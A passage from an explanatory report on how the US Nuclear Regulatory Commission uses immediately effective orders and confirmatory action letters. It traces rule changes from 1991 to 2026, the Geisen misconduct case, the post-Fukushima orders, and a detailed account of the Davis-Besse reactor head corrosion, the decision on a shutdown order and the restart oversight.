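| March 22 | The 20 days end for Lakeshore's sworn answer and for hearing requests from anyone else | Yes |
| March 26 | The presiding officer finds the evidence inadequate and refers the ruling to the Commission | Yes |
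| April 16 | The Commission agrees and lifts immediate effect | No |
| September 13 | The full hearing on the order begins | No, unless the NRC has issued another order |

Lakeshore wins on March 26, but its reactor stays shut for three more weeks. The presiding officer rules 15 days after the referral, which is the NRC's general target. No rule sets the April date when the shutdown ends. If the presiding officer had ruled for the staff, the reactor would probably have stayed shut until a decision after the full hearing.

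### The changes of 1991 and 1992

The NRC has been able to make orders effective immediately since 1962. Before 1991, it commonly combined questions and commands in one document, the order to show cause, which required the licensee to explain why the agency should not modify, suspend or revoke its license. The order came with a right to a hearing. In decisions from 1973 and 1980, the agency treated the legal proceeding as beginning when it demanded the explanation, so it could end up in a hearing before it had decided to change anything.

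*Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* (Chilk, 1990), a memorandum by the Commission's secretary, records the Commission's unanimous decision to separate orders from demands for information. Chilk explained that a demand for information need not come with a hearing, and that the commissioners did not want to call it an order in case the word suggested that it must. According to the draft rule attached to the memorandum, the Atomic Energy Act provides for hearings when the NRC moves to modify, suspend or revoke a license, and a demand for information does none of these. Orders are now in section 2.202 and demands for information in section 2.204, so the staff can collect answers first without triggering a hearing.

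The 1991 rule also let the NRC issue orders to people who do not hold licenses. Until then, if an employee deliberately caused a violation, the agency's regulations allowed it to issue an order only to the employer. In the draft's two examples, an order would ban a person from licensed work or require them to notify the NRC before taking it up.

The commissioners also knew that a 1988 case involving Finlay Testing Laboratories had raised doubts about whether the rules could handle a challenge to an order's immediate effect. The rules did not require a quick decision. The draft of February 1990 mentioned the possibility of asking the presiding officer for a stay. By July the NRC was proposing to allow no stays and to make a motion against immediate effect the only way to bring such a challenge.

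In the final rule of May 1992, the NRC acknowledged that someone might lose a job because of an order while the case went on, but it ranked health and safety above that person's right to employment. It aimed to soften the effect by having the presiding officer rule on the motion within about 15 days.

The full hearing on an immediately effective order must also move quickly, but the presiding officer may delay it for good cause. The NRC's 1990 example of good cause was a criminal investigation that a hearing might prejudice. The order remains in force during the delay, which must be consistent with the rights of those affected. The proposal did not allow a similar delay in deciding the motion against immediate effect.

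### David Geisen and the rule of 2015

On January 4, 2006, the NRC barred David Geisen, a former engineer at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, from working in the nuclear industry for five years. The order took effect immediately. In it, the agency charged him with deliberate misconduct for helping to give it information that he knew was incomplete or inaccurate.

The Department of Justice then prosecuted Geisen for making false statements to the NRC. The judge told the jurors that they could convict him either for knowing the statements were false or for deliberate ignorance, which roughly means that he suspected the truth and avoided finding out. The jury convicted him without saying which theory it had accepted, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction.

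The NRC staff tried to use Geisen's conviction in the agency's own case against him. Under a doctrine called collateral estoppel, someone convicted of a crime cannot later dispute, in a civil case, the facts on which the conviction necessarily depended. If the jury had clearly found that Geisen knew the statements were false, he could not have denied it before the NRC's licensing board. But the jury might have found only deliberate ignorance, and the staff conceded that this did not meet the NRC's standard for deliberate misconduct, which required actual knowledge. The board therefore refused to treat the conviction as proof that he knew.

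The staff had to prove actual knowledge from the evidence, and the board decided that they had not done so. In August 2009, more than three and a half years into the five-year ban, the board overturned it. The Commission upheld that decision in 2010.

A federal jury had convicted Geisen of lying to the NRC, but the NRC could not keep him out of the industry because its own standard was stricter. The board's reasoning was sound because nobody could tell what the jury had found, though the result looks odd. The case also shows how much an immediately effective order can do before anyone proves its charges, since Geisen served most of a punishment that the agency later could not justify. He never filed a motion against the order's immediate effect, and he might well have lost one, because the staff would have needed little evidence to defeat it.

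In September 2010 the Commission asked its lawyers to review how NRC cases and criminal prosecutions affect each other, when the agency should issue immediately effective orders in cases that prosecutors are also pursuing, and what degree of knowledge counts as deliberate misconduct. The review led to a 2014 proposal to add deliberate ignorance to the misconduct rule. All six parties that commented on the proposal, including the Nuclear Energy Institute and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, addressed this change. The NRC dropped it because it agreed with commenters that the standard was too subjective to apply easily, and decided that the benefits did not outweigh the added complexity and burden. An individual in Geisen's position could therefore make the same argument today.

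What survived was a clarification of section 2.202. One of the judges on Geisen's board had worried that the section could be read to make the recipient of an order prove that the agency's evidence was inadequate. The final rule of October 2015 divides the task in two:

- The recipient has the burden of going forward. It must start the challenge and produce evidence that the order lacks an adequate basis.
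- The staff have the burden of persuasion. They must convince the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports the order and that immediate effect is warranted.

If the recipient files nothing, the staff don't have to defend immediate effect. If the recipient files a proper motion and neither side convinces the presiding officer, the staff lose. The NRC said none of this was a substantive change, and its 1990 proposal had indeed divided the burdens the same way. The rule also confirmed the presiding officer's power to order live testimony, including cross-examination.

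### What a licensee gives up by consenting

A licensee can avoid all of this by consenting to the order in writing. It may consent to some of the proposed actions and contest the rest. For the actions it accepts, it waives a hearing, findings of fact, conclusions of law, and its right to review. A consent order can therefore specify exactly what a company has promised to do without establishing whether it did what the NRC alleged.

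The consent rule dates from the 1991 revision, although Chilk's draft described it as a record of existing practice. The requirement that consent be in writing was new, and was meant to reduce the chance that the NRC would issue a confirmatory order misstating what the parties had agreed.

A licensee's consent to an order does not bind anyone else, so a neighbor or a state may still ask for a hearing, but only within the limits that the court accepted in *Bellotti*. In practice, the staff and the licensee mostly settle the terms between themselves.

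### The backfit rule and the orders after Fukushima

Under 10 CFR 50.109, the NRC must normally show in a written analysis that a backfit would substantially increase the protection of the public or of security, and that the increase justifies the cost. Without such a rule, a licensee that had built a plant to one set of requirements could repeatedly have to make expensive changes that brought little benefit.

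The NRC can skip the cost analysis when a change is necessary to bring a plant into compliance with an existing requirement or the licensee's own written commitments, when the change is necessary for adequate protection, or when the NRC is defining or redefining what adequate protection means. The agency must still document its reasons, but if it has to act immediately, it can document them afterward.

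After a violation, the compliance exception often covers an order that only makes the licensee obey the requirement it broke. An order that adds something new, such as a permanent outside reviewer, is harder to fit under that exception. The staff might then have to argue that adequate protection requires the reviewer, or show that the benefit is worth the cost. The backfit rule does not apply if the licensee consents, so a confirmatory order can include measures that the NRC would have struggled to justify imposing. Section 2.202 makes the same exception for consent under newer kinds of license, which have their own protections against change.

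The NRC used its power to impose new requirements without a violation on March 12, 2012, a year after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. An earthquake and tsunami there had cut off the power that the plant needed to cool its reactors. The NRC issued three orders to US licensees, none of which accused a company of breaking a rule:

- Order EA-12-049 required plans and equipment to keep reactor cores and spent fuel cool, and containment intact, after an external event worse than the plant's design allowed for.
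- Order EA-12-050 required reliable vents at boiling water reactors with two older types of containment, so that operators could relieve pressure in an accident.
- Order EA-12-051 required instruments that could reliably show the water level in spent fuel pools.

The Commission treated the first two orders as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to weigh their cost. It did not make that claim for the pool instruments, but exempted that order from the backfit rule, saying the instruments would significantly enhance safety. The exemption is a little uncomfortable, because the rule exists to make the agency justify changes that are useful but not essential. It suggests that the backfit rule restrains the Commission less after a major accident than in ordinary times.

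All three orders took effect immediately, which made their deadlines binding from the first day, but licensees had until the end of 2016 at the latest to finish the work.

### Whether Executive Order 14300 has changed section 2.202

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The NRC last amended section 2.202 on March 30, 2026, according to the text in force that July. That amendment appears to have added references to part 53, a new set of reactor licensing rules. The procedure for contesting an order remained as it was after 2015.

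The NRC has since finished a large revision of its hearing rules, published on November 3, 2026. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the new schedules for contested hearings set strict deadlines but do not apply to enforcement cases. The NRC's March proposal for the rule contained no amendment to section 2.202. In it, the NRC noted that neither the executive order nor the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on nuclear licensing, addresses schedules for enforcement proceedings.

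The new rule may still affect outsiders who want a hearing on an order, because it tightens how they must present their case under section 2.309. They must now identify the legal requirement behind each complaint and state whether they object that something is missing or that it is inadequate. The changes apply to proceedings that the NRC announces from December 3, 2026. In March the agency had also proposed to end discretionary intervention, by which a board can admit someone who lacks standing. This would make little difference to outsiders, because the NRC found only two cases since 2004 in which a board had allowed it. In one of them, an enforcement case, the Commission reversed the board.

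ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes another rule finished in the fall of 2026, on the use of government test data in license applications. The rule amends parts 50 and 53, not part 2, which contains section 2.202. Goldberg (2026), in *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, reported that on September 11 the NRC also proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor licensing and oversight regulations. The backfit rule is in part 50, so an overhaul this broad could affect what the NRC may impose by order even if section 2.202 stays the same.

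## Davis-Besse, 2001: the shutdown order that was not issued

In November 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Oak Harbor, Ohio, so that its operator, FirstEnergy, could look for cracks. The staff thought cracks were likely but had no direct proof. The agency never issued the order, and it let FirstEnergy run the reactor for about seven weeks past the NRC's target date. When FirstEnergy inspected the reactor, workers found that acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

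No accident followed, but in May 2004 the GAO called the damage the most serious safety issue in the US commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island. Both the GAO and the NRC's Inspector General criticized how the agency reached its decision. Much of the dispute is about how much evidence a regulator needs before closing a plant.

### Cracked nozzles and boric acid

Davis-Besse's fuel sits in a steel vessel full of hot, highly pressurized water, under a bolted lid called the vessel head. The head was 18 feet across and six inches thick. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles passed through it, most of them for the control rods that slow or stop the nuclear reaction. The nozzles were made of alloy 600, a nickel alloy that can crack under stress in hot reactor water.

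A crack that runs around a nozzle can make it snap. The pressure may then shoot the nozzle out of the head, letting cooling water escape through a hole two to four inches wide. A crack that runs along the nozzle's length is less likely to break it but can let water seep out.

The water contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction. When a little of the water leaks, it usually flashes into steam and leaves dry white crystals that do not corrode steel. Under some conditions, though, part of the leak stays wet, and the acid becomes more concentrated as the water evaporates. It can then eat through carbon steel, the main material of the head, at up to four inches a year. If the acid ate all the way through the carbon steel, only a thin stainless steel lining that was not designed for the job would hold back the water. If the lining burst and the backup safety systems failed, the core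 would probably melt.

### From the bulletin to the compromise date

In the spring of 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. The NRC and the industry then ranked the country's 69 pressurized water reactors by their risk of similar cracks. Twelve, including Davis-Besse, either had known cracks or were highly susceptible to them.

In August the NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01. A bulletin requires licensees to respond but not to do anything else. The twelve reactors' licensees had 30 days either to describe their plans for inspecting the nozzles by December 31 or to explain why their reactors would still meet the rules until a later inspection. A thorough inspection required shutting the reactor down. The licensees of all the highly susceptible reactors except Davis-Besse and D.C. Cook Unit 2 offered to inspect by December 31. The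 NRC let D.C. Cook Unit 2 wait until mid-January because the reactor had been shut down for about a month that fall.

FirstEnergy wanted to wait much longer. In September it proposed to inspect in April 2002, after a refueling shutdown already planned for March 31. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so its staff judged the proposal by five safety principles taken from the guidance on license amendments, as the GAO describes:

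- The plant meets the existing requirements for inspecting the head.
- It keeps enough "defense in depth", meaning several independent barriers against a release of radioactivity.
- It keeps enough safety margin.
- The change adds little to the chance of core damage.
- Someone monitors the head and nozzles.

In mid-September the staff concluded that Davis-Besse met only the first. Under the existing requirements, inspectors did not have to remove the insulation above the head, so a licensee could comply without seeing all of its nozzles.

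On November 21 the staff sent the commissioners a draft order that would have shut the reactor down by the end of the year. About a week later, the NRC told FirstEnergy that the commissioners had the order and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, to name an operator who would start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke, and to shut down by February 16, 2002.

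On November 28 Brian Sheron, the NRC manager who led the decision, asked his staff whether they could accept the February date. Three of them objected. According to GAO's consultants, Sheron then asked whether anyone thought it was unsafe to keep the plant running until February. Nobody did, and the NRC accepted FirstEnergy's offer within days.

After the February shutdown, FirstEnergy cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head and found three cracked nozzles. On March 7 it found the hole, where the acid had corroded through all six inches of carbon steel to the lining, which had bulged slightly and begun to crack. NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. The agency kept the plant shut for two years.

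In a preliminary analysis in May 2004, the NRC estimated that the head would have lasted another 2 to 13 months after February 16. FirstEnergy had first asked to run the reactor six weeks past that date, which might have used up most of the remaining margin. The threat of an order may therefore have helped, even though the NRC never issued one.

### The NRC's risk estimate

The staff estimated how likely the cracks were to cause core damage, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment. It breaks an accident into steps, estimates the chance of each one, and multiplies them. For Davis-Besse, the GAO gives these figures:

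| What the staff estimated | Figure | In plain odds |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a nozzle breaking off and letting out coolant | 2 × 10⁻² per year | 1 in 50 per year |
| Chance that such a break would damage the core | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 370 |
| Resulting increase in the frequency of core damage | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year | 1 in 18,500 per year |
| Increase in the chance of core damage over the seven weeks | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 200,000 |

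The third figure is the product of the first two. Seven weeks is about 0.13 of a year, so the last figure should strictly be 7 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 in 143,000, but the staff rounded it down.

Under its guideline for license amendments, the NRC generally refuses a change that raises the frequency of core damage by 1 in 100,000 per year or more, and generally accepts one that raises it by 1 in a million or less. It may approve a change between those values, but only after further analysis. Cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse would have added 1 in 18,500 per year, more than five times the threshold for refusal. This would have roughly doubled the plant's total estimated risk of core damage, which was already between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 15,150 per year.

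The NRC (2004) objected that 1 in 18,500 was only an intermediate step, because nobody had considered letting the reactor run for a whole year. It argued that the staff should average the added risk from those seven weeks over the year, since otherwise running for seven weeks would count as no safer than running for twelve months. The average increase was about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, which the agency considered acceptable.

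The NRC was right that a shorter exposure carries less total risk. But judging risk only by the yearly average can make almost any danger look acceptable if it is brief enough. The agency knew this, since it told the GAO that another of its guidelines was meant to prevent very high risks over very short periods. Even the averaged figure falls in the middle band, where the guideline calls for further analysis. The GAO found no evidence that the NRC had used the averaged figure before February 2004, by which time the GAO's consultants had challenged the higher one.

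### What the consultants criticized

The GAO had hired three professors of nuclear engineering, John Lee and Gary Was of the University of Michigan and Thomas Pigford of the University of California, Berkeley, to examine the estimate. Their most serious criticism was that the staff had left out corrosion. The staff had considered only cracks that might snap a nozzle and ignored lengthwise cracks, although leaks from lengthwise cracks probably caused most of the damage.

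The consultants also couldn't establish where the figure of 1 in 50 came from. They interviewed about a dozen people closely involved in the decision, who variously attributed it to FirstEnergy, its contractors and a scientist at Argonne National Laboratory. The NRC explained the figure in February 2004. FirstEnergy had put the frequency of a broken nozzle at about 1 in 390 per year, assuming that its past inspections would have missed only 5 percent of leaks. NRC staff gave those inspections no credit, which raised the figure to about 1 in 29. One staff member then lowered it to 1 in 50 because he thought the assumptions about crack growth were too pessimistic.

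Refusing to rely on incomplete inspections was sensible. FirstEnergy had also left the four nozzles at the center of the head out of its calculation because an engineering study suggested they would not crack. Three of the four turned out to have cracks right through the wall.

The staff had never calculated how uncertain their estimate was. They told the consultants that it was accurate "to within a factor of 2 or 3" but gave no basis. FirstEnergy's and the NRC's figures for a broken nozzle differ by a factor of almost eight, so the real uncertainty was probably larger. The consultants thought the uncertainty would have been large enough to make the estimate's value questionable.

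NRC officials also disagreed about how much the estimate mattered. Sheron described it as a "calibration point" that gave a rough idea of the risk. Another official told the GAO that he had ignored it when he recommended accepting FirstEnergy's offer, while others had relied on it heavily. One wanted to issue the order because the data on cracking were too poor to show that a broken nozzle was unlikely enough.

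The consultants went too far in arguing that a proper risk analysis would have given "clear guidance for prompt shutdown". It could have done so only if the staff had suspected corrosion. Otherwise, the staff could have correctly calculated the uncertainty in their figures for cracks and still missed the hole.

### The Inspector General's findings and the Commission's reply

The Inspector General reported on December 30, 2002. Nine days later, Richard Meserve, the Commission's chairman, replied on behalf of all the commissioners, accepting one of the five findings in part and calling the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" (Meserve, 2003).

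The Inspector General had found that the staff let the reactor run past December 31 largely because they wanted to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy. Meserve replied that the NRC considers a licensee's costs only after it is satisfied about safety. The GAO found no evidence in the agency's records for either account. Several staff members told the consultants about pressure from industry, Congress and the commissioners to keep plants running, but nobody could say how much it affected the decision. The Inspector General's finding about costs is plausible but unproven. The NRC could have answered it more convincingly if it had recorded its reasons at the time.

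Meserve relied heavily on the staff's unanimous agreement, which the Inspector General's report had also recorded, that no significant safety concern ruled out running the plant until February 16. The agreement was genuine, but the staff reached it only after Sheron changed his question. He first asked whether they accepted the extension, and three did not. He then asked whether the plant was unsafe, and nobody said it was. Someone who doesn't know whether a reactor is safe can honestly give both answers. The NRC is supposed to have reasonable assurance of safety before a reactor runs, which is a much stronger standard than nobody being willing to call it dangerous.

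The commissioners also insisted that the order was only a contingency. According to the memorandum that came with it on November 21, the staff were still talking to FirstEnergy and might accept a later date if the company could justify one. The bulletin had offered every licensee the same option. This answers the suggestion that it was improper to draft an order and not issue it.

It remains unresolved whether the NRC would have issued the order. The director of its reactor office told the Inspector General that he lacked a regulatory basis for the order and so had never intended to issue it. Meserve answered that no senior staff member remembered the director expressing such doubts, and that the agency would certainly have issued the order if FirstEnergy had failed to justify a later date. The NRC's general counsel had approved the draft, which makes the director's doubts hard to explain.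 If he did hold them, FirstEnergy gave up six weeks of operation in response to a threat he did not mean to carry out.

Meserve's other main argument was that it was unfair to judge the staff's decision on the cracks by what FirstEnergy found later, because the staff had not known about the corrosion. But he also wrote that the cracks turned out to be of the size and type the staff had predicted, and he took this as proof that their judgment was correct. This is inconsistent, because it uses later discoveries to defend the decision after rejecting them as grounds for criticizing it.

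The staff could not have known about the hole, but the agency had plenty of warning that something was wrong. From late 1998 to May 2001, FirstEnergy had to clean boric acid out of the containment building's air coolers 28 times. Rust particles turned up in the radiation monitors' filters in 1999. In 2000, according to a FirstEnergy official, the company showed photographs of rust-colored boric acid on the head to an NRC inspector stationed at the plant. The inspector didn't remember them, and told the GAO he would not have thought them significant. A senior manager at headquarters did not believe anyone had contacted this inspector before the decision in November 2001.

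Evidence about corrosion was also available outside the plant. In 1998, the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, had published tests showing how quickly hot boric acid could corrode steel. An NRC official told GAO's consultants that the agency had not considered the results because the institute had not "submitted" them. The institute replied that the NRC charged a fee for submissions.

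In its defense, the NRC wrote that boric acid leaking onto a clean head does not corrode it, and that its staff had understood that FirstEnergy had tried to clean the head during earlier shutdowns. FirstEnergy had recorded the head as cleaned in 2000, but it had not finished the job. The agency also noted, fairly, that a shutdown on December 31 would have revealed the same corrosion. The seven-week delay mattered much less than the years in which nobody connected the rust, the clogged filters and the acid.

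The Commission partly accepted one finding, about the staff's records and their understanding of FirstEnergy's offer. The staff did not produce a written justification until December 2002, a year after the decision. It covered four of the five safety principles and dismissed the fifth, on monitoring, as irrelevant to such a short period. The GAO found no formal analysis of how FirstEnergy's measures had changed the September conclusion that Davis-Besse failed four of the five principles. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing" because such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow the cracks in seven weeks.

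Staff thought the operator assigned to start emergency cooling would reduce the risk considerably, but they learned after the decision that this person would also have other duties. Meserve wrote that the misunderstanding had not affected the risk assessment, which would mean that the staff's estimate left out the one measure they thought important.

### How much proof an order needed

The NRC could have ordered a shutdown on the grounds that Davis-Besse was breaking its license or that it might be in a hazardous condition. The Inspector General accused the agency of requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting down a plant. This criticism is more justified for the license breach than for the hazard.

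Davis-Besse's technical specifications allowed no leakage through the wall of the reactor's cooling system, which includes the head and nozzles. If the licensee found any, it had to shut down the reactor within 36 hours. The rule was clear, but nobody could check the nozzles while the reactor was running, so a breach was hard to prove. Operators could monitor the cooling system's total unexplained leakage, but the limit for that was one gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked about a fortieth of that amount.

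The evidence of a leak was indirect but strong. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that cracks and leaks were likely, and the company's own analysts estimated that one to nine nozzles were leaking. The GAO's consultants expected one or two leaks at Davis-Besse since its last refueling, based on the record of five similar reactors. If leaks occur independently, that implies a roughly 63 to 86 percent chance of at least one leak.

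The commissioners still considered this insufficient. Meserve wrote that the staff could not base an order on a breach of the technical specifications without "known leakage". This seems stricter than the usual standard at a full hearing, where a violation need only be more likely than not. The GAO called this a Catch-22, because the agency could not get proof without first shutting the reactor down.

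One argument for caution was that the NRC does not ordinarily suspend a license over a breach unless the breach was willful and the licensee has failed to correct it. The agency might also have found it awkward to present a judge with evidence that came mostly from other companies' reactors. But the same evidence had been enough to justify asking for inspections.

The draft order rested on the other ground, a potentially hazardous condition, so the NRC did not have to show that Davis-Besse was leaking. It could argue that the cracks at Oconee had revealed a much greater danger than anyone had assumed, and that the existing inspection requirements could not rule it out at Davis-Besse. Meserve wrote that an order of this kind "does not require absolute proof" and that the Inspector General had confused the two grounds. The NRC said there was no legal objection to the draft.

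Meserve's reply is convincing about the law but less so about how the staff made the decision. The NRC did not need absolute proof, but some of the people making the decision seem to have acted as if it did. The director of the reactor office told the Inspector General that it was legally difficult to write an order without knowing for certain that the nozzles had cracked. The consultants found that Sheron had also believed he had no case based on a breach of the technical specifications. The final question to the staff was whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe, which put the burden on those who wanted to close it.

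The deadline added to the confusion. According to the Inspector General, the staff had chosen December 31 because it gave licensees five months to prepare, not because of any scientific analysis. Sheron told the consultants the date could just as easily have been February 28 or March 31. When FirstEnergy objected, the staff had no good explanation for why January would be more dangerous than December. The consultants thought a date based on a risk analysis would have been easier to enforce.

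Meserve called the Inspector General's finding on the date misleading, saying the only question was whether a later date would be acceptable. But if a regulator asks for an inspection because it cannot tell whether a plant is safe, the company that wants a delay should have to show that waiting is safe. The bulletin and the guidance on license amendments both set roughly this standard, but the staff overlooked it during the negotiations.

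The GAO criticized the NRC for borrowing guidance meant for another purpose, applying it loosely, demanding too much proof, relying on a faulty estimate and keeping poor records. The NRC's replies did not rebut most of these criticisms. But the GAO did not conclude that the NRC had made the wrong decision, and it noted how little information the agency had at the time and that no accident had happened.

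### Whether the NRC adopted shutdown guidance

The GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, including which safety factors to consider, how much weight to give each, and how good the evidence must be. The GAO had pointed out the same gap in 1987.

The NRC rejected the recommendation in May 2004. It considered its existing rules sufficient in the vast majority of situations, and wanted its most senior managers to decide unusual cases after consulting the staff. The GAO replied that without clearer guidance, different staff could reach very different decisions from the same facts. In the Davis-Besse case, officials had already drawn opposite conclusions from the same data.

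By February 2004, the NRC had updated its guidance on documenting decisions that let a licensee depart from a bulletin. Its reactor office later adopted a general procedure, LIC-504, for making and recording decisions about newly discovered safety problems. LIC-504 is an internal staff procedure and does not set a binding rule on when a plant must close.

A written standard of evidence would have been more useful than fixed weights for each factor. Fixed weights would not have revealed the corrosion, and they might have made a poor risk estimate look more authoritative than it was. If the guidance had required the staff to be reasonably sure that the reactor was safe, the three who objected on November 28 could have cited that rule when Sheron changed the question.

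## Davis-Besse, 2002 to 2007: from a confirmatory action letter to binding orders

On March 13, 2002, about a week after FirstEnergy found the hole in Davis-Besse's vessel head, the NRC sent the company a confirmatory action letter (CAL). The letter recorded six promises, including one to keep the reactor shut until the NRC approved a restart, which took two years. By then the NRC had decided that promises would not be enough once the reactor was running, and it put some of them into a binding order. The NRC fined FirstEnergy a record amount in 2005 and issued a second order in 2007, after the company's consultants gave a new account of how the hole had formed.

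### How a confirmatory action letter works

The NRC can use confirmatory action letters (CALs) when it has serious concerns about safety, the environment or safeguards (the protection of nuclear material) and the licensee is willing to act. Under the agency's Enforcement Manual, regional administrators and some office directors may issue them.

J. E. Dyer, who ran the NRC's regional office in Illinois, signed the Davis-Besse letter, but FirstEnergy had in effect written the first draft. After talks with John Grobe, a senior official in Dyer's office, the company sent a letter on March 12 listing the actions it intended to take. Dyer's letter restated them the next day, with some clarifications from phone calls, introduced by the words "It is our understanding that you will take the following actions". The NRC (2004) reprinted his letter and its revisions in a briefing book for senior managers.

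Dyer described the six actions as an understanding, but he also listed three things that FirstEnergy was "required" to do under section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act. It had to tell him immediately if it understood the promises differently, notify him and send a new schedule in advance if it could not finish on time, and write to him when it had finished. A licensee may therefore be legally free to miss a deadline in a CAL, but it must tell the NRC.

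Dyer warned that the NRC could still issue an order "formalizing the above commitments or requiring other actions", and that FirstEnergy might face enforcement if it did not act. When the NRC (2002) announced the letter two days later, it repeated that it could issue an order.

The threat of an order matters because breaking a promise is not normally a violation in itself. In April 2004 the NRC (2004) refused to penalize FirstEnergy solely for missing commitments it had made in reply to a formal request for information, explaining that it takes formal enforcement action when a licensee fails to comply with NRC requirements. Those commitments were not part of the CAL, but the same reasoning seems to apply. If FirstEnergy had broken a promise in the CAL, the NRC would probably have had to turn it into an order or show that the company had also broken a rule.

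Such an order would have been much easier to defend than the one the NRC drafted in November 2001, when its staff had no direct proof of cracks. FirstEnergy also could not have run the reactor with a hole in the reactor vessel head. The company gave up little by agreeing to the CAL, so Davis-Besse is weak evidence that a CAL could restrain a licensee that was able and eager to keep operating.

The letter did let the NRC move quickly. An order would have had to set out the violations or hazards, and the NRC did not yet know what had caused the hole. The letter was also easy to change. When FirstEnergy considered replacing the head instead of repairing it, Dyer issued a revised letter in May 2002 that allowed for this. In December the NRC told the company that it no longer had to preserve metal samples at a laboratory in Lynchburg, Virginia, but four weeks later it had FirstEnergy keep them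 until the tests were complete.

Different offices can also use such an informal instrument differently. The NRC Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Use of Confirmatory Action Letters* recommended measures including a central point of control, clearer guidance to make the use of CALs consistent, and periodic audits. The NRC added guidance on processing CALs to its Enforcement Manual in December 2012.

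### The six commitments

The NRC closed the commitments one at a time. In December 2002, Dyer told FirstEnergy in *Update of Confirmatory Action Letter 3-02-001A Status for Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* that only the sixth was complete. The NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004) accounted for all six.

| What FirstEnergy promised | What it did | When the NRC closed it |
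|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the parts needed to find the cause, and let the NRC comment on plans for examining them | Cut additional samples from the old head and sent them to a laboratory | September 2003 |
| 2. Determine the cause and discuss it with the NRC | Submitted a technical report, then seven assessments of management and human performance | September 2003 |
| 3. Check the rest of the reactor coolant system for similar damage | Inspected equipment that boric acid might have reached, and corrected the problems or scheduled the work | March 2004 |
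| 4. Get NRC approval for repairs to the head and for any changes to the core or its controls; a replacement head had to meet the applicable rules | Installed a head from the canceled Midland plant in Michigan and tested it | March 2004 |
| 5. Meet the NRC to obtain approval before restarting | Met NRC managers on February 12, 2004 | March 2004, on approval |
| 6. Within 15 days, submit a plan and schedule for assessing how serious the damage had been for safety | Sent the plan on March 27, 2002, and the assessment in April | December 2002 |

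The third commitment took so long partly because FirstEnergy's first inspections were poor. NRC inspectors found that the company had not decided what condition was acceptable and had not properly trained or certified the people doing the work. After FirstEnergy fixed these problems, the NRC still had questions about corrosion on electrical conduit, the nozzles at the bottom of the vessel, and the containment air coolers. The company had also worked out the causes of damage for only a few of the affected components.

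FirstEnergy sent its technical report on the cause in April 2002, but the NRC kept the second commitment open for another 17 months while it examined the company's management. The agency never fully settled the technical question. Staff called the company's account "a plausible scenario" but had no direct physical evidence of how fast the corrosion had progressed or in what order the damage had occurred. They decided they understood enough for FirstEnergy to use a different head. This was a reasonable basis for a restart, but the timeline remained uncertain enough that the company's consultants could propose a much faster one in 2006.

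The fifth commitment kept the reactor shut, although FirstEnergy had formally promised only to attend a meeting and obtain approval. When the NRC allowed the restart, it wrote that it was removing "the restriction the NRC has placed" on the plant. The agency had thus achieved the main effect of a shutdown order by agreement. A dispute at San Onofre a decade later concerned whether a CAL can amount to a license amendment.

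### The oversight panel and the restart checklist

In April 2002 the NRC set up an oversight panel for Davis-Besse, chaired by Grobe. The panel operated under Inspection Manual Chapter 0350, the staff's procedure for plants in a long shutdown because of serious performance problems. The NRC suspended its routine oversight of the plant and let the panel direct inspections instead. The panel would stay in place after a restart until it was satisfied that the plant was performing safely.

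The panel issued its restart checklist in August 2002, five months after the CAL, and revised it three times. By March 2004 the checklist had 31 items under seven headings, and the entire CAL was only one of those items. Nine items covered FirstEnergy's programs, such as those for controlling boric acid, correcting known problems and making sure the company gave the NRC accurate information. Two covered management and human performance. The rest covered root causes, equipment, readiness to restart and licensing matters, which mostly concerned the new head.

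FirstEnergy's own findings helped justify the wider inquiry. In August 2002 the company told the NRC that management had established a "production focus" and done the minimum to meet regulatory requirements, so people at the plant came to accept damaged equipment. Staff had also treated symptoms rather than causes and not completely removed the acid from the head. The NRC thought this analysis was too narrow to reveal problems in engineering and corporate support. FirstEnergy's later assessments covered those areas and also quality assurance, operations and its nuclear safety review board.

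The panel had good reason to look beyond the damaged reactor head. A cracked nozzle explains why acid leaked onto the head, but not why the company left it there for years. If the company had replaced the head but kept the same management, Davis-Besse might have handled its next leak the same way.

The inquiry also found problems that had little to do with the head. FirstEnergy found that debris might damage the high-pressure injection pumps, which supply emergency cooling water, if they had to recirculate water during an accident. It modified the pumps and tested the changes on a mock-up, and the NRC accepted them in February 2004. During the shutdown, the NRC also became concerned about whether employees felt free to report safety problems, and it added that question to its management inspections. If the NRC had checked only the six promises in the CAL, it could easily have missed both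 issues.

The panel worked fairly openly. By late February 2004 the NRC had held more than 70 public meetings and over 50 briefings for federal, state and local officials, and had received several thousand letters and emails. But outsiders could not decide what went on the checklist. Their formal option was to petition the NRC under 10 CFR 2.206, and it received three such petitions.

One petitioner asked the NRC to revoke the license, or else to reconsider an earlier petition it had refused from the Toledo Coalition for Safe Energy and others. The coalition had wanted an independent party to verify issues related to the head damage. In August 2003 Greenpeace, on behalf of two other groups, asked the NRC to suspend the license and prohibit a restart until FirstEnergy met certain conditions. The NRC (2004) published notice of its decision on April 29, 2004, more than seven weeks after it approved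 the restart.

### The confirmatory order of March 8, 2004

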